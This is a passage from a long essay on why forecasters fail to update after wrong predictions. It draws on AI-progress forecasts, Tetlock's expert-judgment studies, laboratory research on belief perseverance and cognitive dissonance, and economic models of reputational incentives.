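Forecasters who keep predicting slow progress after events have contradicted it make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in an earlier tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of forecasting world events) had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems achieved it that month.

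Single misses like these are weaker evidence about learning than Todd's record, because he explains his errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd writes that progress had sped up in 2024, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. The OBR used the same compromise for productivity. Todd had dropped this compromise by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

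The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). To qualify, the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Counting the other 20 per cent as later or never would move the experts' median to roughly 2057.

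The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to judge. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had already revised their estimate to about four months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

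The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower growth. They expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, up from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of more than two years. Like the IEA's solar projections, their forecast started from the latest figure and flattened out soon afterwards.

Over nine months, the panel slightly raised its forecasts of how much AI will matter to society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

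METR's report on Anthropic prompted larger changes elsewhere. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the general direction was right but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Many of the revisions looked to him like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

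## How do experts defend a forecast that has failed?

Published forecasts show when a forecaster changed a date or a growth rate, but seldom how the forecaster explained the miss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for their explanations. In the 1980s he had watched political advisers rationalize their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that President Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. In a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

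For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada for five-year forecasts, with a probability for each. Some of the Soviet specialists predicted in 1988 that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian. Some of the South Africa specialists expected white minority rule to continue or grow harsher. The Canada specialists forecast whether Quebec would break away. Tetlock interviewed the specialists again once he knew the outcomes.

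Many of the experts had been very overconfident. Forecasts they had made with at least 80 per cent confidence came true at most 40 per cent of the time. In the interviews, the experts rated possible explanations of what had happened on a nine-point scale. Tetlock was looking for belief-system defences, which are arguments that a failed forecast does not count against the theory behind it.

| Defence | Average rating, inaccurate forecasters | Average rating, accurate forecasters |
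|---|---|---|
| Background conditions changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| It almost happened (Soviet Union) | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| The timing was off | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Forecasting means little | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The first defence is that one of the forecast's assumptions failed, so events never tested the theory. Samuelson's appeal to bad weather is an example. A Soviet specialist might similarly say that the forecast assumed a leader as willing to use force as his predecessors.

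In the second defence, experts accept that the test was fair but say that their forecast almost came true. Specialists who had expected a more authoritarian Soviet Union said that the hardliners' coup attempt in 1991 had almost succeeded. Those who had expected white rule to last in South Africa said that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

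The third defence is that the event is still coming. A forecaster who expected Quebec to leave Canada can say that it will leave later. The fourth defence is that politics is too unpredictable for any forecast to show much about how well the forecaster understands it.

Two results did not fit the pattern. The timing defence made no difference for South Africa, perhaps because people who had predicted that white rule would survive could hardly say after it ended that they had only been early. For Canada there was no clear "almost happened" effect, possibly because Quebec's independence really did almost happen. Only 50.6 per cent of Quebec's voters chose to stay in the referendum of October 1995, and even forecasters who had got the outcome right could see how close it was.

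Failure hardly reduced the specialists' confidence. Inaccurate forecasters rated their confidence in their own understanding at 6.5 on average, and accurate ones rated theirs at 6.8. The forecaster in the first section was 80 per cent sure of the old growth trend. By Bayes' rule, a miss lowered that figure to 57 per cent, and a success would have raised it to 89 per cent. Two such forecasters, one wrong and one right, would end up 32 points apart on a scale of 100, compared with 0.3 points on a scale of nine for Tetlock's two groups.

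These averages do not show which experts changed their confidence, and the two groups may not have started out equally confident. But in a later article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Possible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock looked separately at the experts who had been wrong. Those who relied heavily on the defences tended to keep their confidence, while the others tended to lose some of it.

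### Near misses that experts refused to accept

The 1998 study also tested how experts react when a near miss casts doubt on their theory. According to one theory of world politics, states combine against any state that threatens to become too powerful, so Hitler's defeat was more or less inevitable. Tetlock asked historians and analysts about ways the war could have gone differently. For instance, Germany might have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations.

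Experts who were committed to a theory were more sceptical than their colleagues of stories about how history could have gone differently. They could deny that the first step in the story was possible, deny that it would have led to the second, or accept both and insist that history would have ended up in much the same place. They used the last argument most, and it is the hardest to check.

Taken with the forecasts, this suggests a double standard. Experts accepted that events had nearly gone differently when this helped them defend a forecast, but resisted the idea when it counted against their theory. Either response might be right about a particular event, but it is less likely that the close calls are always the ones that help the expert.

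### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts used the defences much more than others, and Tetlock could partly predict which. He measured how strongly each expert preferred simple, settled explanations by asking how far they agreed with eight statements, such as that they disliked questions with many possible answers. He also asked them whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was. Two raters, who did not know whose answers they were reading, scored the replies from 1 to 7. A reply scored 1 if it mentioned only causes pushing in one direction, and 7 if it fitted opposing causes into a wider system.

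Tetlock combined the two measures because they largely agreed. Experts who more strongly preferred simplicity and closure were more likely to say that their failed forecasts had almost come true and to reject near misses that threatened their theories.

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) extended this work to a much larger sample. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, it covers 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003. Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who interpret the world through one favourite theory, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty. Most people fall somewhere in between. He took the names from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

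Foxes made more accurate forecasts than hedgehogs. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that neither years of experience nor working within one's own speciality made such a difference. How experts thought also mattered more than what they believed. Hedgehogs held very different ideologies, so their errors cannot all have come from one shared bad theory.

But foxes were also less accurate than simple rules, including one that continues the recent past. That rule resembles the robust forecasts that Castle and colleagues recommended to the OBR. The experts' stories about why this time would be different made their forecasts worse on average.

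Flexibility has drawbacks too. Tetlock asked some experts to consider whether Canada would break up and to give a probability to each of many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58, and 2.09 among foxes, who found too many of the scenarios believable. When foxes scaled their answers back to a total of 1, their forecasts were only as accurate as those of hedgehogs.

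### Reputational bets

Interviewing experts after a forecast fails doesn't show how much they ought to have changed their minds. Tetlock therefore asked each expert, before the outcome, how likely it was that his or her own view of the situation was correct, how likely the outcome was if that view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. Bayes' rule uses these answers to calculate how much each outcome should change the expert's confidence in that view. Tetlock called this a reputational bet, because the expert stakes the credibility of a view on what happens next. He later asked the experts how confident they still were, and compared the actual change with the change Bayes' rule required.

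Collins notes that few experts considered other views unprompted, and that they nearly always worked out their odds as if their own interpretation were true. Without the question about the rival view, most of them would have had no other view to compare a surprise with.

After a wrong forecast, foxes revised their beliefs by 59 per cent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. Some hedgehogs became surer of the view that had just failed. After a correct forecast, foxes made 60 per cent of the required revision and hedgehogs 80 per cent, according to LeCompte's review, *Expert Political Judgment*.

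Foxes were slow to adjust their beliefs after both successes and failures, whereas hedgehogs took most of the credit for a success and little of the blame for a failure. Levy and Peart described the same asymmetry in economics textbooks.

The table shows how much this matters over a series of forecasts by applying Tetlock's average percentages to each result. In this example, the forecaster is again 80 per cent sure of the old trend, and a miss has a probability of 0.2 if that view is right and 0.6 if the rival view is. The results come in the order miss, success, miss, success, miss, and the last row repeats that order.

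| Confidence in the original view | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After one miss | 57% | 67% | 76% |
| After one miss and one success | 73% | 75% | 84% |
| After three misses and two successes | 37% | 53% | 84% |
| After six misses and four successes | 8% | 30% | 87% |

Six misses in ten are exactly what we would expect if the rival view were right. The fox learns this slowly, while the hedgehog ends up more confident than at the start, despite never ignoring a result completely. The example shows how someone can respond to every result and still learn nothing from the series. Real experts don't behave this neatly, since the percentages are averages over many people and questions, and the probabilities are invented.

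### Could the experts have been right?

The gaps in the ratings from the 1998 study are weaker evidence against inaccurate forecasters than they seem, because accurate forecasters had nothing to excuse. Someone who correctly predicted the decline of the Soviet Communist Party has no reason to claim that background conditions changed, so a low rating from that person is weak evidence of honesty or open-mindedness. Inaccurate forecasters would have rated the excuses higher even if every excuse had been true.

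Tetlock warned against dismissing experts' defences as "transparently defensive post hocery", because each is a valid objection in some cases. A coup that nearly succeeds is evidence that hardliners were strong, and a forecaster who had said so deserves some credit. That credit is limited if the forecaster had called the predicted outcome 80 per cent likely, because the forecast then left little room for a coup to fail.

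The study also covers only three national outcomes. Although 93 specialists took part, all those who studied a given country faced the same history, so their forecasts were not 93 separate tests. Experts who were wrong about the Soviet Union probably shared other opinions too, and those opinions may have affected how they rated the excuses.

The ratings are self-reports, too. A specialist can tell an interviewer that forecasting means little while privately being shaken, or falsely claim to be open-minded on a questionnaire. Experts also tended to remember giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had. This error could not affect Tetlock's judgement of who was right, because he had the original forecasts on record, but it may have affected how much the experts thought they had to explain.

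The link with cognitive style is better evidence of bias. Whether the Soviet coup nearly succeeded does not depend on whether the person judging it likes tidy explanations, so if that preference predicts the answer, it is influencing somebody's judgement. The biased group might be the foxes, who could be too ready to give up a sound theory. We cannot tell from the 1998 ratings alone which group was closer to the truth.

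Tetlock's 1999 article also reports that experts who had been more confident in their forecasts used more defences when those forecasts failed. This may reflect wounded pride, but it can also be reasonable. A person with strong grounds for a theory should suspect the data, or an outside cause such as the weather, before doubting the theory. The finding counts against the experts mainly because their confidence had been so poorly justified.

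The reputational bets avoid several of these problems because they measure experts against their own earlier statements. But an expert may learn afterwards that the forecast failed for a reason nobody had thought of, and may then be right to revise their view by less than the bet required. This could explain why foxes fell short by about 40 per cent. It explains the difference between foxes and hedgehogs less convincingly, because LeCompte reports that the two groups disputed the results of their forecasts about equally often.

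Some of the difference may come from how the percentages are calculated. Hedgehogs made bolder predictions, so Bayes' rule usually requires a larger change in their confidence after a miss than after a success. In the example above, the required fall is 23 points and the required rise is 9. A forecaster who moved 5 points in the right direction each time would make 22 per cent of the required change after a miss and 56 per cent after a success. This is close to the hedgehog pattern, but such a forecaster would lose confidence over a run of mostly failed forecasts, unlike the hedgehog in the table. The calculation also does not explain the hedgehogs who became more confident after being wrong.

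By the time of the book, Tetlock's list of defences had grown to seven, including the claim to have made "the right mistake", such as overestimating a threat because that is safer than underestimating it. He rescored the forecasts to give credit for near misses and prudent errors, but the hedgehogs caught up only under implausibly generous adjustments. An expert who thought near misses were good evidence would apply that rule to everyone. Collins notes that many experts wanted credit for their own near misses, but almost none said that a rival's failed prediction should be forgiven because it had nearly come true.

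### Was it part of the job?

Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a different explanation, based partly on Tschoegl's six years of forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients. The clients consulted several forecasters because they wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. A hedgehog's job was to argue sincerely for an unusual forecast. A hedgehog who moved towards the consensus after each surprise would become what they call a "redundant" fox. On this account, hedgehogs are bound to be wrong often, and the defences help them cope with being wrong.

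This defense works well for people who sell forecasts, and it explains why clients might keep listening to someone with a poor record. The data also support it in one respect, because the mean forecast of all the hedgehogs was about as accurate as that of all the foxes. The hedgehogs' extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out, so a client who consults both a pessimistic hedgehog and an optimistic one may lose little accuracy.

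But Tetlock's experts were not performing for clients. He had to promise wary professionals anonymity to get them to take part, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The study also had no public winners or losers, so nobody outside it could reward a hedgehog for standing firm or punish one for backing down. These conditions also gave the experts little reason to try hard, and Collins suspects that they answered many questions without much thought. Carelessness could explain poor forecasts, but it would not by itself make hedgehogs respond four times as strongly to being right as to being wrong.

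## Why do people hold on to beliefs that evidence contradicts?

Tetlock's interviews show which arguments experts used after a failure, but he could not rerun history to find out what made them hold on to their views. Psychologists can give similar people different evidence in a laboratory and compare what they end up believing. They have proposed several mechanisms this way, and later tests have supported some much better than others.

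### Too little change, and sometimes too much

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards asked people about two bags of poker chips. One holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and the other holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

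Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. Most people answered between 70 and 80 per cent, and 70 per cent would have been right after a single red chip. Edwards called this underreaction conservatism, and estimated that it took two to five observations to change people's minds as much as one should have.

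The forecaster in the first section, who was 80 per cent sure of the old growth trend, should have stopped favouring it after two misses. With the degree of conservatism Edwards reported, the forecaster would need between three and seven misses to do so.

People sometimes update their beliefs too little and sometimes too much, and *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews evidence of both errors. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports an experiment that is especially close to the forecaster's problem. People watched a series of red and blue balls and judged whether the experimenter had switched from a mostly red bin to a mostly blue one. They reacted too little when switches were common and the colours were a clear guide to the bin, and too much when switches were rare and the colours were a poor guide. Massey and Wu concluded that people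 attend to the latest balls and neglect the process that produces them.

This finding fits some of the historical cases better than others. Solar additions grew fast and fairly steadily, so the signal was strong, and the IEA reacted too little. Cebr's large revisions during the pandemic look like overreaction to a weak signal. But British productivity figures are erratic and lasting shifts are rare, so according to this finding the OBR should also have overreacted, yet it underreacted.

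### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters later admitted that they had decided the scores in advance. The students understood this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly. The effect generally disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited.

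A simpler correction may be enough. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) repeated the procedure and found that it helped to tell people that both the test and the score were bogus. Some of the original students may have thought the test was real and that they would probably have got a similar score anyway.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, examined whether people hold on to discredited beliefs because they have invented explanations for them. They gave Stanford students descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not. For half of the students the successful one liked taking risks, and for the other half he was cautious. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern. Finally, the experimenters told most of the students that both cases were made up, and asked what they personally believed about firefighters.

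The table shows the results of the second experiment, which had 60 students. Each figure is the percentage of risky choices students expected from good firefighters on new questions, minus the percentage they expected from bad ones.

| What happened to the evidence | Students shown a successful risk-taker | Students shown a successful cautious firefighter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters let it stand | 42 | −39 | 81 |
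| Experimenters withdrew it after students had explained it | 37 | −31 | 68 |
| Experimenters withdrew it, and students had explained nothing | 26 | −10 | 36 |

With no evidence left, the gap between the two groups should have closed, but 45 per cent of it remained, and 84 per cent remained among students who had written an explanation. Each cell had only ten students, and on one of the other two measures the extra effect of explaining was too small to distinguish from chance. In an earlier experiment with 70 students, those who had given a general reason, such as that firefighters must take risks to save lives, held on to their beliefs more than those who had only restated the two cases.

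Holding on to a belief after its evidence has been discredited can be reasonable. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that even an invented case can draw someone's attention to a real cause they had overlooked. But students became equally attached to opposite conclusions, depending on which invented firefighters they had read about, so they cannot all have been right. One student who had read about a risk-taker who succeeded warned the experimenters that nobody would ever believe the opposite.

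An economist who has explained to students why heavy Soviet investment must produce fast growth is in a similar position. The explanation still sounds convincing after the growth figures change. However, these experimenters took evidence away, whereas a failed forecast adds evidence against the belief. The experiments show that a convincing explanation can sustain a belief on its own, but not how well it would do so after repeated forecast failures.

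### Harsher marks for unwelcome studies

People may also look for faults mainly in evidence they dislike. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper selected 24 Stanford students who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not, along with criticisms of both. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how well each study was conducted, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

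Students who supported the death penalty also reported that the evidence had moved them 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. This result made the experiment famous, because it implied that giving both sides the same mixed evidence makes them disagree more.

Lord and colleagues' finding that people on opposing sides move further apart after reading the same evidence has not held up well. They asked students how much they thought their views had changed, rather than measuring those views before and after the reading. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), no later study that took both measurements has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, did find that some people become more extreme, but not often. Others who seemed to have become more extreme had started out neutral and merely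 formed an opinion.

Guess and Coppock also repeated the original procedure online with 118 people in 2014 and got much the same results, including the reported shifts in opposite directions. They think the design is flawed because everyone read the same mixture of evidence and there was no comparison group. When they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received.

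So people rate an unwelcome study poorly but still learn something from it. A forecaster who treats misses this way will learn from them slowly. This does not explain why a forecaster would learn nothing from a long run of misses, let alone why one would grow more confident.

### Escalation after a bad decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive with research money to hand out. Half chose which of a company's two divisions should receive it, while the other half read that somebody else had chosen. All the students then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two.

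Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million, while the other three groups gave it between $8 million and just over $9 million. A struggling division's need for money cannot explain the difference, because students who had not made the first choice saw equally bad results and gave less. Staw concluded that people commit more money to a failing choice to justify having made it.

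Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) looked for the effect in decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of it in seven comparisons with 365 people. There is some evidence for it outside the laboratory, though. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers had no need to defend their predecessors' loans, although a bank may also replace its managers because it has already decided to write off bad loans.

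A forecaster has less to lose from a wrong forecast than a lender has from a bad loan, but a forecast is still a public choice that somebody has to defend. If self-justification were the main cause of repeated errors, forecasts should change when new forecasters take over. Self-justification is a plausible explanation for Samuelson, who put his name to every edition, but less so for the OBR, which got a new chair in 2020 and barely changed its long-run productivity assumption for another five years.

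### Extending a line by eye

Some experimenters have studied the forecaster's task more directly, by asking people to continue a series of numbers or a plotted line. People tend to make the continuation flatter than the trend. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, gave people an imaginary pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked for its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold each year, so it should reach roughly 22,000. About two thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that.

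The IEA also wrongly flattened the trend in its forecasts of solar power. But Samuelson did not flatten the Soviet growth line, and American states kept projecting that traffic would grow at its old rate after it had leveled off. If people always flattened trends, those forecasts would have been too low.

*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) helps to reconcile these cases with its finding that people flatten steep trends but exaggerate shallow ones. People seem to pull every forecast towards the rate at which they think things normally grow. A forecaster who did this would predict too little growth during a boom and too much during a slowdown, which is the pattern the transport department noticed in the states' traffic forecasts. The OBR's forecasts also leaned towards a normal rate, but that rate came from the years before the financial crisis rather than from a general sense of how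 fast things grow.

People who forecast a series repeatedly also rely on their own previous forecast. *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) describes this with the learning formula from the section on British productivity, in which a forecaster moves a share K of the way from the old forecast to the new observation. The formula gives a K of about 0.22 if the trend typically moves a quarter as much as the noise, and about 0.94 if it moves four times as much. People varied K far too little, so they overreacted to noise in stable series and reacted too slowly in series that were changing.

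The OBR's K was about 0.05 by early 2025, well below the best value for either of those series, whereas people in the experiment used too high a K when the series was stable. Students shown only the productivity figures year by year, without the OBR's model or its theory of recovery, might have given up on the old growth rate sooner than the OBR did, though they would also have raised their forecasts after every good year.

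### What happened when the prophecy failed

All these mechanisms slow a change of mind, but *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) argued that failure can strengthen a belief. The book describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue the believers beforehand. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

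By their account, the group had made little effort to win converts before the date. When no saucer came, Martin said she had received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. The believers, who had been turning reporters away, now called the newspapers themselves. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief alongside knowledge that contradicts it. A believer who cannot deny the failure can ease the discomfort by persuading other people, because every convert makes the belief seem more reasonable.

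Festinger and his co-authors expected people to hold on to a contradicted belief only under five conditions. The believers must hold the belief deeply, have done something for it that is hard to undo, and have other believers around them. The belief must also be specific enough for events to disprove it, and the believers must recognise that events have done so.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to dispute almost all of this. The group had been looking for converts for months. Martin's messages were telling her to spread the news as early as April 1954, and in September and October Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her two most important followers, published her prophecy in a UFO magazine. *When Prophecy Fails* also applied a double standard. It treats a conversation in early December, when Martin spent over an hour explaining her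 beliefs to a cemetery salesman, as part of a quiet period, but presents a similar hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of the group's recruiting.

Some of Kelly's evidence is less clear because it dates from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had already failed to arrive once. Festinger and his colleagues could count recruiting on those days as a response to that failure, though they could not say the same of the magazine articles.

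The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He told Laughead that he was losing his faith. Laughead talked about how much he himself had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

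The group broke up soon afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Martin was reinterpreting the prediction, so Kelly goes too far in calling this recanting. Laughead reinterpreted it too, suggesting that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever withdrew the prediction. The couple kept believing in messages from space, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer that a different psychic had promised.

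The historian Aaron Gulyas, whom The Debrief interviewed, thinks Kelly focuses too much on recruiting and overlooks how the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly anticipates this objection and argues that only belief in Martin's own prophecy counts, because Festinger and his colleagues judged earlier religious movements by that standard. Martin and the Laugheads stopped promoting the prediction but kept the worldview that had produced it, much as some of Tetlock's experts gave up a forecast but kept the theory behind it.

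Studies of other groups had already cast doubt on the book's claim. A Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse failed to occur in the early 1960s, and failed predictions reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Many scholars of religion still came to believe that movements usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly attributes this partly to a biased sample, because groups that collapse leave nobody to study. Of five groups in one influential list of survivors, two had broken up at once, one had lost many members, and the fate of another is unknown.

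The theory of cognitive dissonance does not depend on this one case. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted article co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, says that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since 1956. It also argues that the theory never predicted belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. The article cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians read a report that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who thought the report was true then believed more strongly in his divinity. This is the best support for the original claim, but the experimenter could not randomly assign people to believe the report, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

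A large recent test of cognitive dissonance theory gave a mixed result. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays, some of which argued against the writer's own opinion. Writing such an essay shifted people's opinions towards the position they had argued. The theory also predicts a larger shift among people who feel they chose to write the essay, but the study did not find one. Defenders of the theory reply that even the people supposedly given no choice felt fairly free to refuse.

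People can keep a broader belief after a prediction based on it fails, and in special conditions the failure may strengthen that belief for a while. But the evidence does not support the common idea that people normally become more convinced when events prove them wrong.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a forecast every year

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, and most of the participants were students with nothing at stake. Edwards told participants what was in both bags, whereas a professional forecaster has to guess what a rival theory would predict. The forecaster also has a year to think, colleagues who can object and a record of past errors, which might correct the biases that students show. But professionals might instead be more biased than students, because they have held their theories longer, are more practised at explaining away errors and have a reputation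 for consistency to protect.

The experiments also mostly measure a single change of mind, whereas the historical forecasters had many chances to change theirs, and even slow learning adds up. In Edwards's most conservative case, people need five observations to shift their beliefs as much as one observation should. A forecaster who learned this slowly and started out 80 per cent sure of the old trend would be 31 per cent sure after ten misses in a row and 5 per cent sure after twenty. Yet Samuelson's later crossing dates implied almost the same growth gap in 1980 as in 1961. A bias that merely weakens each year's evidence would not explain this unless he began nearly certain or something restored the old belief with each new edition.

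## Do careers and institutions reward keeping the old forecast?

Biases like these keep a forecaster believing in the old trend. But a forecaster who no longer believes in it may still publish it if changing the forecast would hurt them more than being wrong.

### What a revision reveals

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, analysed this problem for a manager who invests in one project over several years. Each year the manager learns a little more about how profitable the project is. Able managers get better information, but their employers cannot see how good it is and must judge it from the managers' decisions.

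The same reasoning applies to forecasters. Suppose everybody initially expects an economy to grow by 3 per cent a year in the long run, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each year a forecaster privately gets a new estimate of the true rate. An able forecaster's estimates are typically off by 0.5 points and a weak forecaster's by 2 points. The table shows how far each typically moves the forecast if both follow Bayes' rule and publish honestly.

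| Year | Able forecaster | Weak forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First (moving away from 3 per cent) | 0.89 points | 0.45 points |
| Second | 0.30 points | 0.37 points |
| Third | 0.18 points | 0.31 points |
| Fourth | 0.13 points | 0.27 points |

The able forecaster makes one large change to the forecast and then has little left to learn, while the weak one starts with a small change and is still making sizeable ones in the fourth year. A client who knows this can judge a forecaster's skill from the revisions alone, long before anyone knows the true growth rate. A weak forecaster who wants to seem able therefore has reason to make a large change at first and then revise less than the evidence requires. Similarly, the managers in Prendergast and Stole's model exaggerate their own information at first, to look like fast learners, and later become unwilling to change course when new information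 arrives.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) point out in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* that the model assumes that what is being learned stays constant and that employers judge decisions without seeing how they turn out. Neither assumption suits a yearly growth forecast. Clients who have watched growth come in at 1 per cent four years running can judge a forecaster without studying the revisions. The model fits better when the outcome is decades away, as with forecasts that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States.

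Marinovic and colleagues describe another incentive, which remains even when everybody sees the actual result. Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 2 per cent, a forecaster's private information points to 4, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3. A client who assumes honesty will infer that the private information pointed to 4, which the forecaster expects to be a point too high. If the forecaster publishes 2.5 instead, the client will infer that the information pointed to 3, which is the growth the forecaster expects. So a forecaster who wants to seem well informed stays too close to the consensus, and if the consensus extends the old trend, the whole profession abandons that trend too slowly.

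Competition has the opposite effect. If most of the rewards go to whoever comes closest, a forecaster gains little by being right when everyone else is too, so forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether careers reward too little revision or too much.

### Looking consistent

In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) model a person who chooses twice between red and blue. Strong types know which is right. Weak types get an unreliable hint before each choice, and the second hint is at least as good as the first. When the two hints disagree, a weak type will repeat the first choice if

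α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

Here α is the share of strong types in the population, β is how much a person minds being exposed as weak, measured against a value of 1 for a right choice, and l is the probability that the first choice was right after all. If the first hint is right 60 per cent of the time, the second is right 80 per cent of the time, and the two conflict, l is 27 per cent. If half the population is strong, people will repeat the first choice once β reaches 0.91, even though that choice is 73 per cent likely to be wrong.

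In one experiment, 64 people estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. Everyone knew that the two totals were equal. Another 32 people each chose one of two estimators for a further task, knowing only how far apart each estimator's two answers were. Three quarters of them chose the more consistent estimator, who earned 10 euros for being chosen. The estimators anticipated this, and their two answers differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 in a group of 72 who did the same task without anyone choosing between them.

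Both groups had the same information, so sincere belief cannot easily explain the difference. Consistency was also reasonable to look for, at least until people competed on it. In the group with nobody to impress, consistent people were more accurate. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), the published version of the research, emphasizes this link with skill. The link almost disappeared among the estimators who were competing.

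A second experiment is closer to the situation of a forecaster who receives new evidence. Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 people to guess the number of peas in a bowl, which held 3,000. Before giving a final answer, everyone learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615. Before learning this, 28 of them had written down a first guess, which the experimenter recorded. Only the final answer affected their pay, yet these 28 ended up about 500 peas further from the truth than the others.

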